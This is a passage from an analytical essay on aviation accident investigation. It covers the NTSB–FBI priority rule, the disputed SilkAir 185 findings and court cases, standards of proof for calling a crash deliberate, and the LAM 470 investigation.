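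Congress gave him only part of what he wanted. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on the House bill, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), confirmed the NTSB's lead role whatever the initiating cause, but added an exception for suspected intentional crimes that the committee had negotiated with the NTSB and the FBI. The committee said evidence had to be preserved from the outset for a possible prosecution. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), Representative William Lipinski said TWA 800 had shown how chaotic an accident scene can become. The exception became law on 1 November 2000 in the National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000.

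The rule is in title 49 of the U.S. Code, section 1131(a)(2), and has three parts:

- **(A) Priority.** The NTSB's investigation has priority over any investigation by another federal agency. Other agencies may take part where appropriate, but not in deciding the probable cause.
- **(B) Transfer.** The NTSB must give up priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, and notifies the NTSB. The transfer does not otherwise affect the NTSB's authority to continue its own investigation.
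- **(C) Preservation.** If a federal law enforcement agency merely suspects such an act and notifies the NTSB, the NTSB keeps priority but must take the necessary steps, in consultation with that agency, to preserve the evidence.

Part (C) allows the police to protect evidence without taking over the investigation, which may be all they need in the first days.

Under part (B), the NTSB loses its priority only if the suspected act was intentional, so it keeps priority even when a mechanic's carelessness may have been a crime. This addresses a real problem, since criminal inquiries into the ValuJet crash in Florida and the crash of a Fine Air cargo aircraft had affected the NTSB's work. In some investigations courts had stopped it from testing critical components, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000). The remedy is only partial,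 because priority over federal agencies does not bind state prosecutors.

The NTSB's priority does not give it exclusive control. When it proposed regulations in 2014 that would have required other agencies to contact its investigator before questioning a witness, the Department of Transportation objected that the NTSB was claiming power to approve other agencies' work. The NTSB then revised the text to follow the statute more closely, as it explains in *Investigation Procedures* (2017). The current regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, still gives the NTSB first access to wreckage and witnesses.

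Congress also ordered the NTSB and the FBI to revise their 1977 working agreement within a year. In 2003 it repeated the order and still called the document "their 1977 agreement", which suggests that the agencies had missed the first deadline. They signed a new memorandum in 2005, which presumes that the NTSB leads immediately after an accident and controls the scene. While the NTSB has priority, the FBI may run a criminal inquiry but must coordinate its work, including interviews, with the NTSB's investigator-in-charge.

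### A low trigger in a prosecutor's hands

For a transfer, the Attorney General need only find that circumstances reasonably indicate that a crime may have occurred. Had the rule existed in August 1996, the explosive traces and the streak of light would probably have been enough. The rule would then have given the FBI a legal basis for leading the investigation, rather than preventing it from doing so. It would not necessarily have got the ATF report to the NTSB either, since the law already required agencies to exchange appropriate information in a timely manner.

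The decision also belongs to the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI. The Attorney General must consult the NTSB's chairman, who has no veto. One argument for this arrangement is that the Attorney General may have intelligence that the NTSB lacks and must answer for any later prosecution. But the department also has an interest in the outcome, and the statute sets no date for reviewing the decision and no procedure for returning priority to the NTSB when the suspicion fades. The lack of a review date or return procedure seems to me the rule's main weakness, given how long the FBI continued after the metallurgists had agreed. European law relies more on advance arrangements between the authorities.

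A low threshold makes sense when the greater danger is treating a crime as an accident. Investigators who make that mistake may break the chain of custody or release belongings that carry traces of a bomb, and the bombers may escape conviction and attack another aircraft. Much of this harm happens in the first days and is hard to undo.

The opposite mistake, treating an accident as a crime, does more harm the longer it lasts, because other aircraft with the same defect keep flying while detectives look for a bomber. According to the Los Angeles Times, one witness at the 1999 hearing read out notes in which he had written at the time that the FBI was "risking hundreds of lives", because a hundred aircraft had the same wiring. Employees may also stop talking to investigators, as a speaker warned at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. A low threshold for transferring the lead in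 the first weeks, with regular review afterwards, would address both mistakes better than the present open-ended transfer. Continuing the safety investigation under FBI leadership reduces the danger of the second, provided that the NTSB receives the evidence.

### The rule in use

The attacks of 11 September 2001 came less than a year after the law changed. The four crashes were clearly deliberate, and the FBI led the investigation. The NTSB supplied technical help, including studies of the aircraft's flight paths, but did not determine a probable cause or publish full accident reports. The NTSB therefore does not always continue an investigation when it has the authority to do so. In this case, the lack of a full NTSB investigation probably did little harm to safety, since the main lessons concerned security and other bodies took them up.

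On 10 August 2018 Richard Russell, a ground worker at Seattle-Tacoma airport, stole an empty Horizon Air turboprop, flew it for over an hour and died when it crashed on a small island. The theft was plainly deliberate, but the crash might have been an accident, because he was not a trained pilot. The FBI led the inquiry, with help from the NTSB. That November the FBI announced that he had acted alone and that the final descent appeared to be intentional. It had looked into his background and possible sources of stress but found no clear motive.

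## SilkAir 185: two agencies and two courts read the same evidence

On 19 December 1997 SilkAir Flight 185, a Boeing 737 less than a year old, was cruising from Jakarta to Singapore in good weather when it dived from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Sumatra. All 104 people on board died. Investigators found no sign of a bomb or fire, and both recorders had stopped before the dive. Two safety agencies then published opposing views on whether a pilot had crashed the aircraft on purpose, the first such disagreement after a major accident.

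Indonesia led the safety investigation as the State of Occurrence. Its National Transportation Safety Committee published the final report, *Investigation of Aircraft Accident SilkAir Flight MI 185*, in 2000. The American NTSB took part because the aircraft was designed and built in the United States, and it commented in writing on the draft report. Divers searched the muddy river by touch, and a dredger then dug five metres into its bed. They raised about 73% of the aircraft by weight, mostly in small mangled pieces, but never found the cockpit's circuit breaker panel.

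### Why the recorders stopped

The cockpit voice recorder stopped at about 4:05 pm local time. About 20 seconds earlier, the captain, Tsu Way Ming, had told the first officer, Duncan Ward, that he was going to the cabin for a while. He offered Ward some water, and the microphones picked up metallic snaps that investigators matched to a seat belt buckle. The recording ended before anyone opened the cockpit door. The flight data recorder ran normally for another six minutes, then stopped. About 35 seconds later, the aircraft began to descend.

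Investigators used elimination to explain the first stoppage, that of the voice recorder. The recorder was in working order. Its electrical supply had not failed, because the data recorder went on logging other equipment on the same supply. A short circuit or overload would have tripped the recorder's circuit breaker with a loud snap, and the recorder would have picked it up because it keeps running for a quarter of a second after losing power. Test flights confirmed this, but the recording from Flight 185 had no such snap. The remaining explanations were a broken wire or somebody pulling the breaker by hand. The test flights also showed that cockpit noise at cruising speed would have hidden the click of a hand-pulled breaker.

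The NTSB argued that the captain was best placed to pull the breaker, which was on a panel directly behind his seat. It accepted that a broken wire could stop a recorder, but thought two unrelated breaks, minutes apart and affecting only the two recorders, were too improbable to consider. The committee replied that it had recovered too little wiring to rule out a break, and that it had never suggested one for the data recorder. This correction is fair, but it leaves the data recorder's stoppage unexplained. SilkAir's lawyers later proposed an electrical failure that spread gradually, which is hard to reconcile with six minutes of normal data and a working radio. Ward answered a routine radio call five minutes after the voice recorder stopped.

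Even if Tsu pulled the voice recorder's breaker, that would not prove he meant to crash. He had pulled one six months earlier, before a flight, to preserve a conversation with another first officer about a disputed landing approach. This shows that he knew how to stop the recorder and was willing to do it, but also that he could have a reason unrelated to suicide. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for stopping the data recorder too.

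### The dive and the stabiliser

Radar showed the aircraft falling from 35,000 to 19,500 feet in 32 seconds. The committee, the NTSB and Boeing tried to reproduce this descent in simulators and computer models. No single failure of the controls or autopilot reproduced it, and a pilot could recover the simulated aircraft by hand after each failure.

The wreckage offered a possible explanation for the dive. A 737's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, tilts to hold the nose up or down without effort from the pilot. Its last recorded setting was about 4.6 units, but investigators found the screw that moves it at 2.5, the furthest nose-down setting the pilots can reach with their electric switches when the flaps are retracted. The change takes about ten seconds of continuous pressure on the switches. That change alone produced an 83-second dive, which was too slow to match the radar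 data. Pushing the control column alone could match the data, but it took more than 50 pounds of force, and the aircraft began to recover when the pilot let go. Moving the stabiliser to 2.5 and rolling the aircraft also matched the data, and the spiral continued even with hands off the controls.

The NTSB concluded that somebody had very likely flown the aircraft into the dive. The committee called the combination one possibility among others and said it had no evidence that a pilot had moved the stabiliser.

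Denis Howe, a retired professor of aircraft design who was a witness for SilkAir in a later trial, challenged this reconstruction on several grounds. Boeing and the NTSB had corrected the radar data, moving one point by about two and a half miles. Howe calculated that the corrected points implied a final vertical speed of about 1,200 feet per second, faster than sound and beyond what a 737 could reach. His figure depends on how quickly the speed built up, since the average over the 32 seconds was only about 480 feet per second, but the other side's witnesses never gave the court a good answer to it. The simulators were also unreliable at such speeds, because Boeing had validated its model only up to 0.87 times the speed of sound and extrapolated from there.

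Howe also argued that the stabiliser screw could have turned after the tail broke up in the dive, and that its fracture suggested a setting nearer 3.05. John Laming, a pilot who gave evidence for the victims' families, replied that even 3.05 would mean about seven seconds of continuous trimming and a very steep dive. This is true only if the screw was at 3.05 when the dive began, which Howe did not accept.

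The engines were at high power when the aircraft hit the river, with the speed brakes stowed. The NTSB considered this inconsistent with an attempt to recover, since the automatic throttle would have cut the power when the dive began unless a pilot overrode it. But extra thrust tends to raise a 737's nose, so a pilot trying to pull out of the dive might have used it, which makes the engine power weaker evidence than the stabiliser setting.

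### The captain's record and the police inquiry

Tsu was a former air force aerobatic pilot and, by most accounts, skilled. After he pulled the circuit breaker in June 1997, SilkAir removed him from his post as an instructor. He appealed and lost. He had traded more than 10 million shares since 1990, and his losses grew until a moderate recovery in 1997. His trading had been suspended twice that year because he had not settled his debts, the second time ten days before the crash. On the morning of the flight, he promised his broker that he would make a payment when he got back.

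The NTSB called these significant financial difficulties. The committee disagreed after the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed its figures. Tsu's assets exceeded his debts, and his household was spending only about 6% more than it earned. His mortgage insurance policy took effect on the day of the crash, but his lender had required the policy, and the insurer had chosen the date without telling him.

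The agencies also disagreed about how much of Tsu's past belonged in the accident report. The NTSB wanted the committee to include an episode from 19 December 1979, eighteen years to the day before the crash. Tsu had dropped out of an air force training flight because of a mechanical fault, and the other three aircraft flew into mountains, killing everyone aboard. The committee thought the episode irrelevant, and investigators could not establish how it had affected him. Matching dates are easy to find in any long life, so the committee was probably right to give the episode little weight.

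The police became involved in August 1999, when the committee disclosed the stabiliser setting and Singapore's representative on the investigation filed a police report. Detectives interviewed more than 160 people in five countries. According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Beryl Claire Clarke v Silkair (Singapore) Private Limited* (2001), they found no evidence that the pilots or other crew had suicidal tendencies or a motive to crash the aircraft. This makes suicide somewhat less likely, but a person can hide such a plan from family and colleagues, and the police had no direct evidence of what happened in the cockpit.

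Ward's record was untroubled, and the NTSB judged Tsu more likely to have made the control inputs largely because of the difference in the two men's backgrounds. This is the weakest part of its case. The stabiliser and the simulations are evidence that somebody put the aircraft into a dive, but they do not show who did.

### How the disagreement became public

In its report, dated 14 December 2000, the committee concluded that the technical investigation had "yielded no evidence to explain the cause of the accident". Three days earlier, the NTSB's Jim Hall had written to the committee's chairman, Oetarjo Diran, that intentional pilot action could explain the accident. Following the consultation rule, the committee made small changes to its draft and printed the NTSB's comments in an appendix, with a reply after each point.

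Most people learned of the dispute from the press rather than the appendices. CBS News described the comments as a rare rebuke to a foreign counterpart. ABC News' *SilkAir Crash Was Probably Intentional* incorrectly reported that the Indonesian investigators had "ruled out pilot suicide". In its replies, the committee accepted that somebody might have disconnected the voice recorder on purpose, but said it had no evidence of this.

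The two agencies reasoned differently from largely the same facts. The committee took each item separately and asked whether it proved anything. The NTSB looked for a single explanation for all of them: two recorders that stopped, a stabiliser at the pilots' limit, a dive that no single failure reproduced, and no distress call. The NTSB's method is better suited to circumstantial evidence, which usually consists of items that prove little individually. It is also easier to misuse, because an investigator with a theory in mind can make ambiguous items seem to fit. The committee overstated its findings by repeatedly writing "no evidence" where it meant "no conclusive evidence".

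Jeziorski, writing in the trade magazine Flight International, called the Indonesian report "evasive and worthless" and recalled that Diran had said in 1999 he was worried about making enemies. The NTSB also had an interest in the outcome, since it represented the country whose industry had built the aircraft. Neither fact shows that either agency was wrong. The Flight Safety Foundation (2001) printed the two conclusions side by side in its summary of the accident.

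### Four questions and four answers

Lawsuits followed in Singapore against the airline and in the United States against the manufacturers. The courts had to answer different questions than the agencies did.

| Body | Question | Who had to prove it | Main evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian committee, 2000 | What caused the crash? | Nobody; the committee chose its own threshold | Wreckage, recorders, tests, interviews | No cause found |
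| NTSB, 2000 | Which explanation fits the evidence? | Nobody | The same material | Intentional action, more likely the captain's |
| Singapore judge, 2001 | Did a pilot crash the aircraft deliberately or recklessly? | The families | The Indonesian report, the NTSB's comments, experts, SilkAir pilots | Not proved |
| Los Angeles jury, 2004 | Did a defective part cause the crash? | The families | Experts on the rudder controls, without either agency's conclusions | Yes, a rudder control valve |

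The first three answers are compatible, because an explanation can be the best available and still fall short of the proof a judge requires to find that one of the pilots killed the 103 other people on board. Only the Los Angeles verdict contradicts the NTSB on the facts.

The dispute in Singapore was about compensation. The Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airline liability, and SilkAir's conditions of carriage capped it at US$58,000 per passenger plus legal costs, or US$75,000 including them. To recover more, the families had to prove wilful misconduct or, for passengers with return tickets from Singapore, either intent to cause damage or recklessness with knowledge that damage would probably result. The judge applied the civil standard of proof but held that a more serious accusation required clearer proof.

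Nobody from the NTSB testified to answer Howe's criticisms. The judge set aside the police findings because the families' lawyer had had no chance to cross-examine the police. He relied instead on the committee's account of the pilots' lives. He found the radar data, the simulations, the stabiliser setting and the recorder stoppages each open to doubt. He gave added weight to the lack of any evidence of suicidal intent, noting that Tsu had been organising a birthday party for his father, due to be held two days after the crash. In October 2001 he dismissed the claims, but said the evidence did not justify concluding that the aircraft had failed either.

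The judgment is defensible on the evidence the judge heard, though he too examined the technical items mostly one by one. The families' lawyer insisted that motive was irrelevant and that he was not alleging suicide, but the judge replied that anyone who deliberately flew the aircraft into the ground must have intended to kill himself. That is true, but it does not follow that a court needs to know why the pilot wanted to die.

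Some of the same families were meanwhile arguing in American courts that the aircraft was defective. SilkAir's lawyer called the two positions irreconcilable. They could not both be true, but the families did not know what had happened and had good reason to pursue both. The airline would owe them more if a pilot had deliberately crashed the aircraft, and the manufacturers would owe them damages if a part had failed.

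### The case for the rudder and the reply

The rudder theory rested on a known fault in the 737. Hydraulic pressure moves the rudder, and a valve with two sliding parts, one inside the other, directs the fluid. If the outer slide jams away from neutral, the inner one can travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way, making the rudder swing opposite to the pilot's command. The NTSB had attributed the 1994 crash of a 737 near Pittsburgh to this fault, and later did the same for a 1991 crash at Colorado Springs, whose cause it could not at first determine. It had also accepted that the valve could jam without leaving obvious marks.

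The absence of visible faults in a valve therefore did not prove that it had worked properly. In SilkAir's rudder unit, the piston and marks on a neighbouring part both indicated that the rudder was deflected to the left. Examiners needed 260 pounds of force to remove the outer slide. The families' experts in Los Angeles relied on electron microscope images of tiny defects in the unit. The Indonesian committee had refused the NTSB's request to state that the rudder unit played no part in the accident.

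But the outer slide was in its neutral position, and the known fault requires it to jam away from neutral. The committee attributed the slide's tightness to the impact, which had deformed the valve housing. Engineers had produced the jam in a laboratory by forcing fluid at 77°C into a valve at minus 40°C, but the committee found that the fluid does not get that hot in flight. SilkAir's unit also had a modification to prevent such temperature shocks.

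The two earlier aircraft were flying low and fairly slowly as they came in to land. At low speeds, a fully deflected rudder can roll a 737 harder than the pilot can counter with the ailerons, the control surfaces on the wings. At cruising speed the ailerons are strong enough, and SilkAir's pilots had 35,000 feet in which to recover. In the simulations, a rudder jammed at full deflection did not reproduce the dive or prevent recovery. Howe answered that there might be some other rudder fault that nobody had yet discovered. That suggestion was not absurd after Colorado Springs, but there was no way to test it without a known mechanism for the fault.

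A jammed rudder valve also would not stop two recorders before the dive or move the stabiliser. Supporters of the rudder theory need separate explanations for both events, while a pilot acting deliberately could have caused them and the dive. On the technical evidence, the NTSB's explanation is considerably stronger.

The jurors did not see the NTSB's analysis because American law bars the agency's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, partly to keep the agency out of disputes over liability. The Indonesian conclusions were also excluded. The families only had to show that a defect more likely than not caused the crash, and nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict in a Californian civil case. The jury ordered Parker Hannifin, the maker of the rudder unit, to pay US$43.6 million to the relatives of three victims. The company later settled with the families.

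## How sure an investigator must be to write that an act was deliberate

A body's standard of proof is how sure it must be before it states something as a finding. The judge, the jurors and the two safety agencies that considered SilkAir 185 did not all have to meet the same standard. Courts have established names for their standards, but safety agencies mostly do not state theirs, even when the finding would be that a pilot deliberately killed everyone on board.

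### The courts' standards

A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. A wrongly convicted person may go to prison, so the law accepts that some guilty people will go free. In a civil case, such as a claim for compensation, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, a standard called the balance of probabilities. American courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", in some civil cases.

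Lawyers are reluctant to turn these phrases into percentages. *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), a paper by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) on its own methods, cites American research in which people generally put the civil standard at just above 50%, the intermediate one at about 66% and the criminal one at 90% or more.

The civil standard becomes more complicated when the accusation is grave. In *Briginshaw*, an Australian adultery case of 1938, Justice Dixon said a court should consider how serious the allegation is, how inherently unlikely the event is, and how grave the consequences of the finding would be. On the more widely accepted reading, the threshold stays at 50%, but the court needs better evidence to conclude that the case has passed it. The Singapore judge took a similar approach to the claim that a SilkAir pilot had crashed on purpose.

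Dixon's considerations matter for different reasons. An inherently unlikely event is less probable before any evidence is considered. The gravity of a finding doesn't affect whether the event happened, but it makes a mistake more harmful, which is a reason to demand more certainty.

### Why the UK Supreme Court lowered the standard for suicide

In England and Wales, a coroner holds an inquest to find out how someone died. Until recently, a coroner or jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard of proof, before returning a conclusion of suicide. The case of James Maughan, who died in Bullingdon prison in July 2016, changed this. According to a UK Supreme Court press summary, the coroner decided that the jury could not safely reach that conclusion, and instead asked them to describe the circumstances on the balance of probabilities. They answered that he had probably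 intended to kill himself. His brother argued that the coroner's request was unlawful because it let the jury find suicide in substance without meeting the criminal standard.

The UK Supreme Court rejected Maughan's appeal by three votes to two in *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire* (2020). Lady Arden, who gave the leading judgment, reasoned that an inquest is not a criminal trial, so the ordinary civil standard of proof should apply. The criminal standard dated from a time when suicide was a crime, as it was until 1961. It also meant that a jury could describe a death in terms that met every element of suicide and still be unable to call it suicide. She thought that the criminal standard probably led to suicides being under-recorded, and that accurate figures help society to prevent others. Courts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already moved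 towards the civil standard.

Lord Kerr, in a dissent that Lord Reed joined, saw nothing wrong with requiring stronger proof for a special category of verdicts. He also thought the coroners' rules of 2013 had made the criminal standard part of statute law, so only Parliament could change it.

The majority applied the same reasoning to unlawful killing, and the Chief Coroner's *Law Sheet 6* (2021) confirms that the civil standard now covers all inquest conclusions. The extension to unlawful killing matters when a pilot deliberately crashes an airliner, because only the pilot's death would be a suicide and the passengers' deaths would be unlawful killings.

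Even under the lower standard, a coroner needs positive evidence that the person took his own life and meant to, and cannot conclude that it was suicide just by ruling out the other possibilities. Lady Arden also cited an earlier case in which a ship's engineer was lost overboard and his employer should have considered how improbable suicide was before assuming it.

### What safety agencies require

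The ATSB knew of few safety agencies that clearly specified a standard of proof, and of none that had a stated policy of varying it according to the gravity of the finding. It quotes a review of the NTSB which found that the meaning of "probable" shifted from case to case, and that people demanded more certainty the "hotter" the investigation was. If so, the NTSB's unstated threshold would tend to be highest for cases such as a suspected murder-suicide on an airliner.

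ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) gives advice on wording but no percentages. Investigators who are certain of a cause should state it outright, and those who are reasonably sure should add "probable" or "likely". They should keep the same qualifier throughout, so that something "likely" in the analysis does not become a fact in the conclusions. If the evidence is insufficient, they should not hesitate to write that the causes remain undetermined.

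ICAO also allows investigators in that last situation to give the most likely scenario if they call it "likely" or "probable". This is risky advice because the best of five explanations may have only a 30% chance of being true. The ATSB warns its staff that "the most likely explanation" only ranks the alternatives and does not indicate how likely any of them is. The NTSB's argument about SilkAir was largely a ranking of this kind.

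### The Australian method

The ATSB avoids the word "cause", which lawyers associate with blame, and looks for contributing factors instead. The starting point is a safety factor, meaning an event or condition that increases risk. It counts as contributing if, without it, at least one of the following would probably have been different:

- the accident would not have happened;
- its consequences would not have happened or would have been less serious;
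- another contributing factor would not have existed.

An event can pass this "but for" test without being a safety factor. If a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work and his delayed train hits a bus at a crossing, the collision would not have happened if he had been on time. But lateness does not make a train more dangerous, so the ATSB would not list it as a safety factor.

When the ATSB writes "probably", it means a likelihood of more than 66%. It briefly used 75% before adopting the verbal scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It wanted fixed meanings because research shows people differ widely in how they interpret such words and underestimate how much they differ.

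| Expression | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely, probable | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

The lowest terms on the scale describe events that the evidence makes improbable. Investigators who lack evidence should say that they could not estimate the likelihood.

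According to the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, investigators test separately whether a factor existed and whether it influenced what followed. When they suspect a deliberate crash, the hard part is establishing that the intention existed. Its influence is usually easy to establish, since an airliner that somebody deliberately flies into the sea would probably not have crashed otherwise.

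The ATSB judges each link in a causal chain separately, so its method is more permissive about factors further from the crash. In its example, a shift roster tires a ship's mate, who makes a mistake and runs the ship aground. If each of the first two links only just meets the 67% minimum, the likelihood that the roster led to the mistake could be as low as 45%. The same would apply to a finding that an airline's weak medical checks contributed to a pilot's suicide and so to a crash. The ATSB accepts this because remote factors are often the most useful ones to fix, and because many links are stronger than the minimum (two links of 90% would give 81%).

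A coroner criticised the threshold after a Metro 23 turboprop crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, in May 2005. He thought it was a mistake to apply such precise figures to human behaviour. He also said that factors of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The ATSB replied that 66% was only a guide to what "probable" means. Many experts might have thought it likely that poor teamwork between the pilots contributed to the crash, but the ATSB had declined to make that finding because there was no usable cockpit recording.

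The ATSB's approach to suicide and sabotage is close to Dixon's. It considers the police or another agency the right body to examine them, includes material about them only where readers need it to understand the accident, and treats the evidence more cautiously than usual.

### How rare deliberate crashes are

The inherent likelihood of a deliberate crash depends partly on how often pilots cause one. In a 2014 study, Lewis and colleagues at the US Federal Aviation Administration counted 8 pilot suicides among 2,758 fatal American aviation accidents between 2003 and 2012, or about 0.3%. None of the suicides was on an airline flight.

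The count included only cases that the NTSB had determined were suicides, so it missed any deliberate crash that the NTSB could not explain or attributed to loss of control. Lady Arden was worried about this kind of under-recording. It makes the argument partly circular, because investigators hesitate to find suicide on the grounds that it is rare, which makes it look even rarer. Investigators could also make the opposite error if they learn that a pilot was depressed and read too much into an ordinary accident.

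Too few airliner crashes have been deliberate to give a dependable rate, and the count depends on whose conclusions one accepts. The crash of SilkAir 185 was deliberate in the NTSB's view, but the Indonesian committee did not reach that conclusion.

### Three clues, counted properly

The numbers in this example are invented. An airliner crashes into the sea, and before looking at the detailed evidence investigators put the odds at 1 to 4 that somebody crashed it on purpose, which is a probability of 20%. They then have three clues:

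- the recorders stopped before the descent;
- the transponder, which answers radar signals, stopped too;
- nobody made a distress call.

For each clue, the investigators estimate how many times more likely it would be after a deliberate act than after an accident. This figure is called a likelihood ratio. Suppose the ratios are 5, 3 and 2. Multiplying the starting odds by all three gives

1/4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 7.5,

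or odds of 7.5 to 1. The probability of a deliberate act is then 7.5/8.5, about 88%.

Now suppose an engineer discovers that the recorders, the transponder and the radio all took their power from one supply. Cutting that supply would have stopped all of them, whether the cause was a fault or a person. Once the investigators have counted the stopped recorders, the loss of the transponder and radio adds no further evidence, so both of their ratios fall to 1. The odds are now 1/4 × 5 = 1.25, and the probability is about 56%.

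At 88%, the finding would meet both the civil standard and the ATSB's. A coroner could in principle still make the finding at 56% if the evidence were good enough, but the ATSB could not. Most people would not consider either figure proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The NTSB combined several clues to argue that the SilkAir crash was deliberate. This reasoning is sound only if the clues do not all follow from one event. The flight's two recorders stopped about six minutes apart, so a single sudden power failure is a poor explanation for both stoppages.

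The starting probability matters just as much. If the investigators had begun with the 0.3% from the American study, the three clues would have raised the probability to only about 8%, even if they were independent. That starting point would be too low, because most of the accidents in that study involved small aircraft and were nothing like an airliner falling out of cruise. But investigators who start from a narrower group, such as aircraft whose recorders stopped before a dive, cannot count the stopped recorders again as a clue.

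### Why "no defect found" may mean very little

Reports on suspected deliberate crashes often say that investigators found no fault in the aircraft. This is stronger evidence of a deliberate act when investigators would probably have found a fault if there had been one. In another example with invented numbers, the starting odds are again 1 to 4, and the only alternative to a deliberate act is a broken part, which could be anywhere in the wreckage. Examiners who have the part will recognise the fault nine times out of ten.

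If salvage crews raise 90% of the aircraft, the examiners will find an existing fault 81% of the time and miss it 19% of the time. Finding nothing is then about five times as likely if there was no fault as if there was one, so it raises the probability of a deliberate act from 20% to about 57%. If the crews raise only 10%, the examiners will miss an existing fault 91% of the time, and finding nothing raises the probability to just 22%.

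The share of wreckage recovered is only a rough guide to how sure investigators can be. Salvage crews raised most of the SilkAir aircraft but not the circuit breaker panel, which might have helped explain why the recorders stopped. Some faults also leave no mark, as the NTSB accepted for the 737's rudder valve.

Even a thorough search rules out only the faults that someone thought to look for, so the Supreme Court's warning against finding suicide by elimination is good advice for engineers as well as coroners.

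### From "undetermined" to "suicide"

Investigators who suspect a deliberate act can choose among several wordings, each of which commits them to more than the last.

| Wording | Which questions it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Undetermined" | None | Action, deliberateness and motive |
| "Control inputs" | Action, but only in part if it does not name the pilot | Whether the pilot meant to crash |
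| "Intentional" | Action and deliberateness | Motive |
| "Suicide" | Action, deliberateness and a little of motive | Why the pilot wanted to die |

Official findings have differed in how firmly they attribute a crash to a deliberate act. Malaysia's investigators could not determine why MH370 disappeared in 2014. The NTSB attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir 990 to a pilot's control inputs but did not determine his reasons. French investigators found that the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 crashed it in 2015 to kill himself.

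"Intentional" is the easiest of these words to misread. A pilot who pushes the nose down in a mistaken attempt to save the aircraft also makes an intentional input. A careful report would specify whether the pilot meant to crash or only to lower the nose.

The phrase "control inputs" can also be too vague. ICAO's manual recommends impersonal wording to reduce the suggestion of blame, for example "the late application of reverse thrust" instead of the crew's mismanagement of the thrust reversers. Such wording omits little that readers need after a runway accident, since the remedy is much the same either way. But when a crash may have been deliberate, readers need to know whether the investigators could not tell which pilot made the inputs or preferred not to name him. Elsewhere in the manual, ICAO asks investigators to state such ambiguities openly.

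### Whether to name intent

Investigators have good reasons to report what a pilot did without saying what he intended. Recorders and wreckage are much better evidence of what he did than of what he wanted. A dead pilot cannot contest a wrong finding about his intent. His family has to live with the accusation, and a finding of suicide can cost them insurance money or employment benefits. Some improvements, such as a back-up power supply for the voice recorder, are worth making whatever the pilot intended.

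But other remedies depend on intent. Better training may prevent a mistake, but if the captain wanted to die, regulators should look at how pilots report mental illness, what doctors may disclose, and whether anyone should be alone in a cockpit. A report that mentions only "control inputs" gives regulators little basis for choosing between these remedies. ICAO's manual supports naming intent where the evidence is good enough, since it tells investigators not to withhold a cause merely because readers might infer blame.

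The ATSB's categories partly avoid the problem. Its reports can list an "other factor that increased risk", which includes factors whose contribution the investigators could not establish. Investigators could therefore write that an airline had no confidential way for pilots to report depression, and recommend one, without finding that a depressed pilot caused the crash. But organisations are less inclined to act on such findings, and the ATSB complains of often hearing that a problem "had nothing to do with the accident".

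On balance, a safety agency should call an act deliberate when the evidence meets a standard the agency has already published and a remedy depends on whether the act was deliberate. It should also state how likely it thinks the finding is to be correct, because "intentional" alone could mean anything from just over 50% to near certainty. It can usually leave motive to the police, unless the motive points to something a doctor, an airline or a regulator could have done to prevent the act.

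## Germanwings 9525, LAM 470 and European law

LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 crashed sixteen months apart, each after one pilot left the cockpit and the other set the autopilot to descend to an altitude below the ground. People outside banged on the locked cockpit door. Unlike SilkAir 185's recorders, which stopped before its dive, the recorders on both flights kept running through the descents and gave investigators direct evidence of what happened in the cockpit. The Namibian and French safety agencies each attributed the crash they investigated to the pilot who had stayed in the cockpit, though the French agency went much further in describing the pilot's intentions.

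### LAM 470

On 29 November 2013 an Embraer 190 of LAM Mozambique Airlines, flying from Maputo to Luanda, crashed in Bwabwata National Park in Namibia. All 33 people on board died. Namibia led the investigation, and the NTSB retrieved the data from the flight recorders in Washington.

Namibia's Directorate of Aircraft Accident Investigations described the sequence in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2014). After the first officer went to the lavatory, somebody turned the altitude selector down from 38,000 feet in three steps, to 4,288, 1,888 and 592 feet. The ground at the crash site is about 3,390 feet above sea level. The autopilot then flew the descent with the engines at idle. Somebody also opened the speed brakes, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and the rate of descent rose above 10,000 feet a minute. The voice recorder picked up chimes and repeated banging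 from someone trying to get into the cockpit.

The directorate had to show that a person, not a fault, had made these changes. If the automatic throttle had failed, a caution would have appeared in the cockpit and in the recorded data. None appeared when the throttle disengaged, so the directorate inferred that somebody had switched it off. One later caution remained unexplained, but it came more than four minutes into the descent, so whatever triggered it cannot have started the descent. The pilot also kept adjusting the target speed until 25 seconds before the impact, which he could not have done if he had collapsed.

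Three weeks after the crash, before this analysis was complete, the head of Mozambique's civil aviation institute told reporters that the captain had clearly intended to crash. The final report followed in April 2016, and its formal statement of cause is more guarded. The statement, as quoted in AeroInside's *LAM E190 over Botswana/Namibia on Nov 29th 2013, captain intentionally crashed aircraft* (2016), attributes the crash to autopilot inputs by "the person believed to be the Captain" and does not use the words "intentional" or "suicide". Journalists were more direct, as in The Namibian's *Mozambique plane crash was intentional*.

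The investigators used the guarded phrase because no camera filmed the cockpit and they had to identify the captain from the recorded conversation, in which one pilot asked to go to the toilet and the other replied "no problem". One of their six recommendations was that ICAO study cockpit cameras that would show who was flying and where their hands were.

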